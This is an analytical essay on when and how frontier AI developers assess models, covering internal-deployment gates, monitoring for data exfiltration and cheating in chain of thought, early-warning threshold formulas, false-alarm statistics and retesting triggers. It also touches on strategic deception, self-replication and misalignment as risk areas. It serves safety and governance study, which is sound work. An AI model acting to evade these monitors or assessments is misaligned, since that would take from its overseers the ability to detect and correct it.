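The gate matters because, according to the November account, a model in internal use leaves the research sandbox and gets access to the internet, the staff's Slack messages, OpenAI's source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, since the model can now directly affect the systems the company uses to develop and run its products. Containment is less effective at this stage, so the company depends more on the model's alignment and on monitoring.

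Before the move, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as bypassing security restrictions. It also replays records of past work in Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave, and measures how easy the model is to monitor. For example, a model that writes out its intention to cheat in its chain of thought is easier to catch than one that doesn't.

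Replays use real work, so they resemble normal use more closely than invented tests, and a model may find them harder to recognise as tests. But they contain only the tasks that staff gave to earlier models. Staff will give a more capable model harder tasks and more freedom, and replays can't show how it will behave under those conditions. OpenAI therefore continues to monitor all use of its frontier models inside the company, especially for attempts to send confidential data outside. It also applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons to internal use as to customer use.

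Google requires approval before internal deployment in fewer cases. If a model has reached a threshold for AI research or misalignment, a governance body must judge the remaining risk acceptable before any high-risk internal use. This rule works only if Google knows by then that the model has reached the threshold, but the only full assessment it guarantees for a new model comes before external deployment.

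Google can't measure one of its thresholds in advance, because a model reaches the level for accelerating AI research only once its use has substantially sped up progress. Google may use data on its own pace of research to judge this, which is sensible, since no outside group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. But it can collect that data only after its researchers have started using the model. Tests of research ability can give some advance notice but can't confirm that the speed-up has happened.

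Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and they also cover models it has not released. In August 2026 it used one to disclose an internal model, Model 2, that was more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi, who was sceptical of the reports at first, welcomes them and notes that Anthropic revealed a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming. The reports let outsiders learn about models they can't use. But staff can start using a new model between reports, so periodic reports can't replace a review before internal deployment.

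Delaying only a model's public release can also increase risk. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that companies shouldn't delay public release unless they also delay development and internal use. One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos from the public for more than four months. During such a delay, the company's researchers can keep using the model, perhaps to build its successor, while outsiders have little chance to discover its faults. The delay still protects against misuse by customers, but whether it lowers the total risk depends on what the company does with the model in the meantime.

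A fixed waiting period would deal with internal use more directly. The company would have to wait a minimum number of days after training ends before first using the model internally outside the test environment. Outsiders could check compliance by comparing two dates, without judging a test or a safety case, and a team in a hurry could not shorten the wait by interpreting a doubtful result generously.

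The number of days is hard to choose, however, and past access for outside testers is a rough guide. METR had 12 days with OpenAI's o1-mini and 6 with o1-preview in 2024, and 7 days with a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, according to figures collected by miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Those models were much weaker than newer ones, which can work on far longer tasks that take longer to test. A week or two is long enough for automated tests and some work by experts, but not for a laboratory trial with human participants.

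It is also unclear when the waiting period should start. If every new version restarts the count, a company that updates its model weekly could never let staff use the latest one under a ten-day rule. If only a new pre-training run restarts it, a large gain from reinforcement learning would involve no wait. The rule would need a test for important changes, much like Google's, which would make it less simple. It would also need an exception for the people who test and monitor the model, and someone would have to stop that exception from growing. The weights would still need protection against theft during the wait. A waiting period makes most sense as a minimum that guarantees time for tests, whose results then decide whether staff get the model.

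### Before release

By this point the developer can test the model together with the filters, account checks and monitoring that will surround it. For a leading model, OpenAI attacks these safeguards with an automated system and publishes the results of its safety and capability tests in a system card, 日本時事新聞 reports. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. OpenAI reviews the alerts from internal deployment to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed. Because these alerts come from weeks of ordinary work by the company's own staff, they provide evidence that it can't get from a laboratory test.

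Before a model is released to the public, nobody can measure how a very large number of users will behave. Employees rarely try to build weapons with it, and a few dozen hired attackers won't think of everything that the public will try.

An assessment just before release informs the decision whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A pre-release assessment is therefore early enough to apply the "High" rule, but applying the "Critical" rule requires assessing the model while it is still being developed. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the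 recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

Google's April 2026 framework sets out the most explicit procedure for deciding which versions of a model need a full assessment.

1. Before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, Google carries out a full assessment, which it calls a "critical capability assessment". The central part is a set of early warning evaluations, built around specific paths to harm. Google tries to give the model suitable tools and computation, so that the tests also cover systems that others are likely to build with it. Experts then consider other evidence, including outside evaluations.
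2. When Google finishes a later round of post-training, it checks various checkpoints for a "material capability change". It looks at where the version came from, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, and compares it with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment.
3. If the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, Google asks whether the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It may run light versions of the early warning evaluations, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds.
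4. If the change could undermine those reasons, Google carries out another full assessment before it deploys the new version externally.

In step 2, Google compares new versions with a fully assessed model so that small gains can't add up unnoticed. Suppose Google fully assesses a model in January, and new versions in February, March and April each score three points higher than the one before on a general benchmark. By April, Google would see a nine-point gain over the January model, whereas comparing each version with its predecessor would show only three-point gains.

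Step 3 saves work, since a version that has become much better at translation may be no more dangerous than before, but it also adds a judgement that could be wrong. Caputo and colleagues warn that capability tests can miss risks when a model's abilities are "jagged", meaning very strong in some areas and weak in others. For example, a round of post-training might improve a model's laboratory planning a lot but its general benchmark scores very little. Google's light tests might catch this, but Google says in its framework only that it "may" run them. Running the automated ones after every round of post-training would make such misses much less likely, probably at modest cost.

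Google also allows an exception to step 1, under which it may skip the full assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. The responsible governance body must first decide that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. For a critical threshold, this requires a safety case. A full assessment would then not change the decision, since Google has in effect assumed the worst about the model's abilities and judged the deployment small enough to be acceptable anyway. This is reasonable for misuse, as long as the group stays small and trustworthy. It is less convincing for misalignment, since a model can act against its user's wishes even when the user is a trusted tester.

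### After release

Releasing a model gives its developer a large amount of new evidence. OpenAI has AI agents and human reviewers look through past use for cyberattacks, work on biological weapons, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and misbehaviour by the model itself. According to 日本時事新聞, this review can combine information from several accounts, while a filter judges a single request. A group that spreads a harmful project over ten accounts might therefore pass every filter and still be noticed later. The drawback is that the model has already given its answers by then.

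Google may revise its safety cases, risk assessments and safeguards based on what it learns from monitoring a released model. Important changes to a safety case go back to the governance body for review. At this stage, a developer may decide to strengthen a filter, restrict who can use an ability, or assess the model again. OpenAI restricts some abilities from the start, offering its strongest help with cyber defence and the life sciences only to professionals it has vetted, through programmes called Daybreak and Rosalind.

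A new assessment doesn't always require new capability tests. If the model hasn't changed but a skilled criminal group has appeared, or someone has published a new jailbreak, Caputo and colleagues suggest combining the old test results with the new information about threats. If a new technique makes models more capable, the developer has to run new tests, perhaps on many older models at once. They propose grouping models trained with similar amounts of data and computation, and testing one from each group with the best new techniques. This would save a lot of work if similar models respond similarly to those techniques, which they say researchers still have to establish.

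They also expect developers and regulators to fail to foresee some ways of making released models more capable. The first evidence of a dangerous ability may then be an incident. Good incident reporting can limit the damage or, if the weights are already public, at least help defenders prepare and help the next developer decide what to test before publishing.

### Assessment points, tests and decisions

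| Point | Main tests and evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecasts from smaller models | Whether to start, and how well to protect the weights |
| Pre-training checkpoints | Ability compared with the forecast | Whether to continue as planned or add precautions |
| Start and continuation of reinforcement learning | Cheating, containment tests, monitoring alerts, dissent report | Whether the run may start or continue |
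| End of post-training | Change in ability, strength of refusals, alignment tests | Whether the model needs more safeguards or a full assessment |
| Before internal deployment | Alignment, ease of monitoring, replays of past work | Whether staff may use the model outside the sandbox |
| Before release | Full assessment, attacks on safeguards, outside testing | Whether to release, to whom and with which safeguards |
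| After release | Patterns of use, incidents, new tools and threats | Whether to restrict, repair or reassess |

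## How far below the critical threshold should the warning be set?

The early warning threshold has to be low enough that a company can get its safeguards working before its models reach the critical threshold, even if the warning comes as late as possible. Suppose the company assesses a model on 1 March and finds it just under the warning threshold. A slightly better checkpoint passes the threshold the next day, but nobody finds out until the next assessment on 1 June. The company then needs until 1 October to analyse the result and put safeguards in place. That is seven months after the March assessment, and its models have been improving throughout, so the warning threshold must be at least seven months of progress below the critical one.

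The March result may also have been wrong. If the test read too low, the model had already passed the warning threshold in March and was closer to the critical threshold than the company thought. The buffer therefore needs a second part to cover measurement error.

### The formula and its assumptions

*B = g(D + L) + zs*

Here *B* is the safety buffer, *g* is the growth in capability per month, *D* is the assessment interval in months and *L* is the response time in months. The standard error, *s*, is the typical size of a test's random error. The company chooses *z*, the number of standard errors to allow for. If the errors follow a bell curve and *z* = 1.645, a test result will be too low by more than *zs* only one time in twenty. A company that fears a missed warning much more than a false alarm should choose a larger *z*.

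Cutting a month from the time between assessments shrinks the buffer as much as cutting a month from the response time, so a company that can't test more often can get the same benefit by building some of its safeguards in advance.

The formula assumes that the company can measure both thresholds and every test result on one scale. It also assumes steady growth, so a sudden jump in capability would break it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption about growth. It assumes no large jumps in general capability as long as computing power, research effort and other inputs increase gradually, but it doesn't assume any limit on progress per calendar month, because AI may speed up AI research. If this is right, a company has to keep re-estimating *g* and move its warning threshold whenever the pace changes.

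### A worked example

One convenient scale is the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, then fits a curve for each AI agent relating task length to the probability of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and each doubling of the horizon counts as one step.

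The following numbers are invented. A company decides that a model with a time horizon of 40 hours on hacking tasks would reach the critical threshold. Horizons double every four months, so *g* is 0.25 doublings per month. The company assesses its models every three months, needs four months to respond, and has a test with a standard error of 0.3 doublings. With *z* = 1.645, the buffer is

*B* = 0.25 × (3 + 4) + 1.645 × 0.3 ≈ 1.75 + 0.49 ≈ 2.24 doublings.

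The warning threshold is then 40 / 2^2.24, or about 8.5 hours. A company that worries about tasks that take a working week has to start preparing when its models can handle tasks that take one long day.

The result depends heavily on the pace of progress:

| Time for one doubling | Growth in seven months | Buffer | Warning threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.00 doublings | 1.49 doublings | 14.2 hours |
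| 4 months | 1.75 doublings | 2.24 doublings | 8.5 hours |
| 2 months | 3.50 doublings | 3.99 doublings | 2.5 hours |

A company that relies on an outdated growth rate can therefore lose much of its warning time. METR (2026) reports that its original data showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A company that used this figure would set its warning at 14.2 hours. If its models' horizons were doubling every four months, the part of the buffer meant for growth would last four months, but the assessment interval and the response together take seven, so in the worst case the safeguards would be three months late.

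The 5% chance of missing the model because of measurement error is a worst case. It applies when the last assessment that could still give enough notice falls a full seven months before the model reaches the critical threshold. If that assessment falls later, the model has improved further and the test is more likely to catch it. Averaged over all possible timings, the chance that this assessment misses the model is below 1% in the example.

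### How accurate the measurements are

A standard error of 0.3 doublings is optimistic for current tests. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the upper bound of its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. If these are the upper ends of 95% intervals, the standard error fell from about 1.1 doublings to about 0.6. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the company would set the warning at 3.4 hours with the old test and 5.9 hours with the new one. The difference is slightly more than three months of progress, which is more than the company could gain by cutting its assessment interval from three months to zero.

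METR still describes the intervals as very wide. It had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Both thresholds in the example are in this range.

In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. From this estimate alone, a company using the example's thresholds could not have told whether the model was still below the warning threshold of 8.5 hours or already past the critical threshold of 40 hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimated 37.7 hours for the same model on a different set of tasks, using an AI model's predictions of how long humans would need. Both estimates may be right, since a model can be better at one kind of work than another, so a threshold of 40 hours means little unless the company also specifies the tasks.

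Newer models have made the problem worse. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. In the formula, faster growth raises *g* and poorer measurement raises *s*, and both lower the warning threshold.

Researchers know the pace of progress better than they know where any one model stands. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or almost five months of progress in the example.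 Counting failed human attempts, which METR had left out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

Repeating the test doesn't remove a systematic error, because every repetition contains it. A company can avoid much of the problem by setting its critical threshold using the same tasks it tests models on. It could ask security experts which of those tasks a dangerous model could complete, then set the threshold at the corresponding time horizon. If METR-style human times were all too long by the same factor, the threshold and the test results would both be too high by that factor, and the ratio between them would still be right.

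Doublings may not be equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The example avoids the 2-to-30-minute range, since even its lowest warning threshold is 2.5 hours. A company with a warning at 5 minutes and a critical threshold at 30 would have a buffer of more than two and a half doublings, but a model might cross it with very little improvement.

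### What repeated testing costs in false alarms

The margin *zs* guards against missed warnings, but it also lowers the threshold and so makes false alarms more likely. In the example, a model with a true horizon of 6 hours will read above 8.5 hours in about one test out of twenty. If a company runs twelve such tests with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46, or 46%.

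Checking three versions of a model in four risk areas already takes twelve tests. If the errors have a common cause, such as the same badly chosen tasks, the chance of at least one false alarm is lower than 46%. But false alarms are then likely to occur together, and they may look like independent confirmation of each other.

A false alarm matters less at a warning threshold than at a critical one, because the company only has to start preparing and doesn't have to stop. But it still spends money and uses researchers' time on safeguards it could have built later, and staff who have seen several false alarms may take a real warning less seriously. Several methods can reduce the number of false alarms, but each can also delay a real warning.

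The crudest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the alarm level. The company would have to raise it by about 0.3 doublings to keep the chance of any false alarm in twelve tests down to 5%. At four months per doubling, a real warning would then come a little over a month later.

With a **confirmation test**, the company repeats the assessment after an alarm and treats the warning as real only if the second result is also above the threshold. The two tests need different tasks, or the second may be wrong for the same reason as the first. If each has a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm 0.25% of the time, and the chance of acting on at least one false alarm in twelve rounds falls from 46% to 3%.

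Some of that gain is illusory, however. If the second test takes two weeks, the models improve by another 0.125 doublings before the company responds. A real warning also has to pass both tests, so the worst-case chance of catching it falls from 95% to about 90%. To make up for both effects, the company would have to lower the warning threshold from 8.5 to about 7.3 hours, and the model with a 6-hour horizon would then have about a 32% chance of causing a confirmed false alarm in twelve rounds. The company can do much better by starting the cheaper preparations after the first alarm and leaving the expensive ones until after the second. If the early preparations make up for all the lost time, the chance of a confirmed false alarm drops below 10% for the same level of protection.

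**Sequential testing** shortens the test when the result is clear. The testers give the model one task at a time and stop as soon as they have enough evidence. Suppose a model at the warning threshold solves 60% of the tasks and a safely weaker one solves 40%. Each success multiplies the odds that the model is at the threshold by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. If the testers start with even odds and want at least 19 to 1 either way, they stop when the numbers of successes and failures differ by eight.

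Either kind of model needs about 37 tasks on average, while a test of fixed length with 5% error rates needs about 65. Models in between take longer, and one that solves half the tasks needs 64 on average and sometimes far more. The extra tasks may add only a few hours or days if they are automated, but the method suits laboratory trials poorly because each extra participant may need weeks of supervision.

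A **cumulative-sum chart**, a tool from industrial quality control, detects small deviations that persist over many tests. After each test, the company notes how far the reading lies above the forecast, subtracts a small allowance and adds the remainder to a running total, which never goes below zero. The company raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. With a standard error of 0.3 doublings, a common choice would be an allowance of 0.15 and a limit of 1.2. Four readings 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 doublings above the forecast would bring the total to 1.3 and set off the alarm, although none would look alarming alone.

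With these settings, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 340 tests. It detects a lasting rise of one standard error after about eight tests on average, while a rule that considers each reading separately and has the same false alarm rate needs about 25. Eight quarterly assessments would take two years, so the chart is almost useless for full assessments. Weekly screening tests would cut the delay to two months, provided that their errors are largely independent. With weekly tests, the company can use the chart to detect that capability is growing faster than it assumed, which means that *g* is too low and the warning threshold too high.

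### How Google sets its alert thresholds

Shah and colleagues describe a method close to the formula. They define a capability level at which misuse could occur and match it to a test score. The company then forecasts when its models will reach that level and prepares safeguards accordingly.

Google's current framework leaves more to judgement. Google may base an alert threshold on expert assessments and other information as well as test results. If progress speeds up and the safety buffer no longer seems adequate, Google may test more often, which shortens *D* in the formula, or adjust the threshold, which enlarges *B*.

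Experts may know things that a score doesn't show, such as that a better set of tools is about to appear or that a model failed a test for a trivial reason. But Google's framework gives no figures for the buffer, the expected growth or the response time, so an outsider can't check whether the warning would come early enough.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Google tested more often and introduced safeguards faster after Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. These measures shorten both parts of the delay, *D* and *L*, so the remaining buffer lasts longer. But a company that already tests as often as it can, and whose safety staff are fully occupied, cannot speed up this way and has to rely on the buffer it set in advance.

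### Shanghai AI Lab's yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Lab uses scenarios to set its warning instead of a distance on a scale. Its red line is an unacceptable outcome, and its yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to that outcome. The lab describes each threat by the setting in which people use the model, the person or fault that could set off the harm, and the abilities the model would need. In July 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) applied this scheme to 18 models from American, Chinese and European developers.

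If a model is in the green zone, its developer can release it in the usual way and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

No model crossed a red line, but the results differed widely between risk areas. The last column of the table shows which areas the laboratory updated in version 1.5 of the report, published in February 2026.

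| Risk area | Result for the models, July 2025 | Updated in version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None past the yellow line | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research | None past the yellow line | Yes |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Strategic deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow | Yes |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most | No |
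| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned | No |

Yellow lines have a clearer meaning than a threshold of 8.5 hours, since crossing one means that a model could contribute to a particular kind of harm. But they are less useful for judging timing. Most models were already in the yellow zone for persuasion, but that rating doesn't show whether the red line was three months or ten years away. A developer would need another measure within the yellow zone to decide how urgently to prepare.

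For biological and chemical risks, Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and said that stronger claims would require detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. The cautious course for an early warning is to treat such a result as a crossing. The margin *zs* has the same effect in the formula, because a model counts as past the threshold when the test can't rule that out with enough confidence.

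The later edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its evaluations ended on 31 January 2026, almost seven months after the first edition's cutoff. It cites METR's finding that task horizons double about every seven months as one reason for testing again. At that rate, the leading models' task horizons would have nearly doubled between the two editions.

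The hacking tests became more realistic with the addition of 17 complex scenarios, for a total of 32 environments. In a separate set of hacking challenges, the models quickly solved tasks of low to medium difficulty but consistently failed those that required long planning. They often succeeded at the first attempt or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own mistakes. Less than six months later, agents running on newer OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face.

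Liu and colleagues also found that recent reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. One of their proposed safeguards reduced shifts of opinion by up to 62%. But their summary table no longer includes the risk zones of the 2025 edition, so it is hard to tell whether the newer models came closer to a threshold. The update also omits biological and chemical risks, the area with the least conclusive result.

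The 2025 results seem out of date, given more recent figures. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that developed the yellow and red lines with Shanghai AI Lab, runs a separate monitoring platform with a risk index for each area. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that, over a year, the highest index rose 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

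These indices don't always rise steadily. In some model families, including DeepSeek and Qwen, an index peaked early and then declined, while the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. A constant growth rate would fit such a measure poorly, so a company using the formula should apply it to raw capability and track the strength of its safeguards separately.

### A lower warning for open models

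Developers who publish a model's weights need a different buffer because they can't add filters or withdraw the model afterwards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, adapted the yellow and red lines to such models for Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They argue that open models may need lower capability thresholds than closed ones, because a skilled group can remove the safeguards and pass the altered model on to people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

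Developers of open-weight models also need to measure a different capability. A company that keeps its weights private can assess the model as customers will use it, with its safeguards in place. The developer of an open model needs to assess the most capable version that a well-funded group could produce by training it further. If such training doubles a model's time horizon, someone who wants to misuse a model that scores 20 hours at release could turn it into a 40-hour model.

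The formula still helps a developer that plans to publish its model's weights decide when to begin preparing, but even a large buffer can't cover everything that happens after publication. Tse and colleagues therefore connect the yellow zone to the form of release. A developer can first give access to vetted researchers or offer the model only through its own servers, rather than publishing the weights at once. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, letting selected security partners examine it before wider access and publishing the full weights last.

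### Dangers without a single scale

Many dangers depend on several abilities at once. A group that wanted to build a biological weapon would need knowledge, laboratory skill, materials and a way to avoid detection, and a model might help with only some of these. The model's average test score could rise steadily while the model still lacked one necessary ability, or barely change when the model gained it.

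A company can use several of the key risk indicators that Campos and colleagues propose, each with its own threshold, and apply the formula to each one separately. This helps because laboratory planning may improve faster than biological knowledge and may be harder to measure. But each added indicator is another source of false alarms. If harm requires all the abilities together, the company can reduce false alarms by concentrating on the ability that models are furthest from acquiring. Tse and colleagues call such abilities "bottleneck capabilities". This works only if attackers can't get around the bottleneck, for example by hiring a technician who has the missing skill.

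The UK nuclear industry has comparable zones with numerical limits. It treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). AI developers have much less data for their estimates. The Frontier Model Forum describes AI risk estimates as mostly qualitative, and says the numerical ones often come from experts rather than historical data (*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, 2025).

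Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company use its risk tolerance to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. The company still has to judge how much risk is acceptable, but it must do so before it knows how its newest model has performed.

The critical threshold can also move if a company judges its models against what rival models can already do. If rivals improve as quickly as the company does, the threshold may keep rising and the company's models may never reach the warning. In mid-2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic avoided this in its initial assessments by comparing new models with a fixed baseline from 2023. A fixed baseline suits an early warning better. A company can still consider rival models when it decides how to respond to a warning, without changing the level that triggers it.

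The formula also requires judgement, because someone has to choose the 40 hours, estimate the response time and decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid a missed warning. A company that wants to postpone a warning can assume slow growth and a fast response, just as a company facing a numerical risk limit has an incentive to produce low risk estimates. But some of these assumptions are easy to check later. If a company assumed a response time of two months and its last set of safeguards took five, its next buffer should cover three more months of growth. With horizons doubling every four months, that alone would lower the warning threshold in the example from 8.5 hours to about 5.

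## How often should assessment be repeated, and what should trigger it?

The buffer calculation measures the assessment interval in months, but models don't improve at a steady rate. A model may improve more in two weeks of reinforcement learning than in the next six months of deployment. Companies have therefore looked for measures that track the change more directly, such as the computation used to train a model or its scores on general benchmarks.

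| What the company watches | Changes it registers | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar months | All of them, eventually | Anything that happens quickly between two dates |
| Effective compute | Larger training runs, better training algorithms | New tools, and often gains from post-training |
| General benchmarks | Most broad improvements, from any stage of training | Narrow gains in a dangerous field |
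| Pre-training loss (average error in predicting text) | Progress in pre-training, even in small amounts | Reinforcement learning, new tools, wider access |
| Events | New tools, wider access, published weights, new jailbreaks | Gradual progress, and events whose importance nobody recognises |

A calendar rule is the easiest for outsiders to check, since they need only two dates, and the company can't delay a test by arguing that little has changed. But the company also has to retest unchanged models, and a new training run can progress far before the next test is due. METR found that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 than before, so an interval that was short enough in 2025 may be too long now.

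Effective compute takes more work to measure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined it by comparison with a baseline model. If a new model does as well on relevant tasks as the baseline would with four times the training compute, its effective compute is four times the baseline's, however much compute it actually used. Anthropic planned to track this during pre-training by measuring performance on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its thresholds, such as code and science, and called the method an open research question.

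The scaling law *L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)* shows why the measurement is delicate. If the baseline has prediction error *L₀* and the new model has error *L*, effective compute has risen by the factor

*K = ((L₀ − E) / (L − E))^(1/α)*.

With *α* = 0.1, an invented value, a fourfold rise in *K* corresponds to only a 13% fall in *L − E*, the part of the error that more training can remove. A 1% mistake in estimating that part changes the estimate of *K* by about 10%. Nobody can observe *E* directly, so larger mistakes are possible.

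A company can run general benchmarks on the finished model, including its tools, to detect gains from post-training that a pre-training measure misses. But if a model already solves 96% of a benchmark, its successor can score at most four points higher, however much better it is.

Some changes can call for reassessment without altering the model. Giving a model a web browser doesn't change its training computation or its loss, and its benchmark scores change only if somebody reruns the tests with the browser. Opening a model to the public after a trial with fifty trusted testers doesn't even change what the model can do. A list of events that require reassessment can cover such cases, but only if somebody thinks of them in advance.

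### The first numerical rules

The three companies that wrote the earliest frameworks all used growth in effective compute as a trigger for testing, along with a second trigger. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for evaluation whenever effective compute more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind said in May 2024 that it was aiming to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

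By 2025, Anthropic had turned its rule into a test of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if automated tests in risk-relevant fields showed a fourfold rise in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic counted the second kind of progress in calendar time because it had no better way to measure it. The rule also covered existing models, so better prompting and scaffolding alone could make a model due for a full assessment.

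A rise in compute contains *n = ln R / ln f* steps, where *R* is the factor by which compute rises in total and *f* is the factor for one step. A hundredfold rise contains 6.6 doublings, 3.3 fourfold steps or 2.6 sixfold steps. How long each step takes depends on the pace of progress. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, from three times the computation and three times the efficiency. At double the rate of progress, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

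| Rule | Steps in a hundredfold rise | Time per step at 9× a year | Time per step at 81× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2× | 6.6 | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Anthropic, 4× | 3.3 | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Google DeepMind, 6× | 2.6 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

Anthropic's six-month limit would have required a full assessment before its fourfold step at the slower pace, and after it at the faster pace. This is a good reason to use both, since a company then doesn't have to predict how fast its models will improve. Google DeepMind's three-month limit would nearly always have come before its sixfold step, because effective compute would have to grow about 1,300-fold a year to rise sixfold in three months. The sixfold step mattered mainly for models still in pre-training, which have no fine-tuning progress to count toward the three-month limit.

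Compute rules also space tests unevenly over a training run. For example, a 100-day run at a steady rate might use the same algorithms as the previous model and end with 100 times its computation. The new model would match the previous one at the end of day 1. A doubling rule would then require tests on days 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, a fourfold rule on days 4, 16 and 64, and a sixfold rule on days 6 and 36. Apart from the assessment of the finished model, the doubling rule gives four tests in the first 16 days and none in the last 36, while the sixfold rule gives none in the last 64.

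Spacing tests by multiples of compute makes sense if each multiple brings a similar gain in ability. But a company that fears theft or an accident during the run may care more about how many days a dangerous checkpoint could go unnoticed. It could also require a test at least every, say, two weeks during a large run.

The original Anthropic policy also set a safety buffer of a sixfold rise in effective compute. If a model passed the warning level just after one test, its effective compute could rise fourfold before the next, leaving a factor of 1.5 to cover the company's response and any measurement error. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute rises by a factor of 1.5 in a little over two months.

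Anthropic found this buffer hard to put into practice. In October 2024, after a year under the policy, it reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one field to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict buffers with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. The company thought this posed little risk while capabilities rose fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might later need quantitative predictions.

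According to the same review, Anthropic finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended, and said the extra days had allowed better elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic methods, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering or choosing the best of several attempts.

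A rushed test can miss an ability that a careful one would find, so Anthropic had a real reason to allow more time. But it gave itself three more months when three more days would have solved the problem it described. In the earlier worked example, three extra months of delay lowered the warning threshold from 8.5 hours to about 5. Anthropic could have kept testing every three months and allowed a short grace period for elicitation, as long as it started each test on time.

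### From fixed steps to judgement

None of the three companies now uses a fixed multiple of compute to decide when to test again. Google uses the comparison of general abilities described earlier to look for a "material capability change" since the last full assessment, but gives no numerical threshold for "material".

OpenAI dropped the doubling rule when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The revised framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and agents that substantially advance the state of the art, including important ones for internal use only. It also covers major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing them to fine-tune it or publishing its weights. Smaller updates are covered if they turn out to be unexpectedly capable. The safety reviews OpenAI described in November 2026 add two fixed times for assessment, before internal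 use and again before release.

OpenAI's list covers changes in access and gains that need little new training, both of which the doubling rule missed. A compute rule had become less useful because, as OpenAI notes, advances in reasoning let it improve models without a major new training run. But the last item on the list is circular, since OpenAI can know that a small update is unexpectedly capable only after testing it. The rule therefore works only if OpenAI runs its automated tests on every update.

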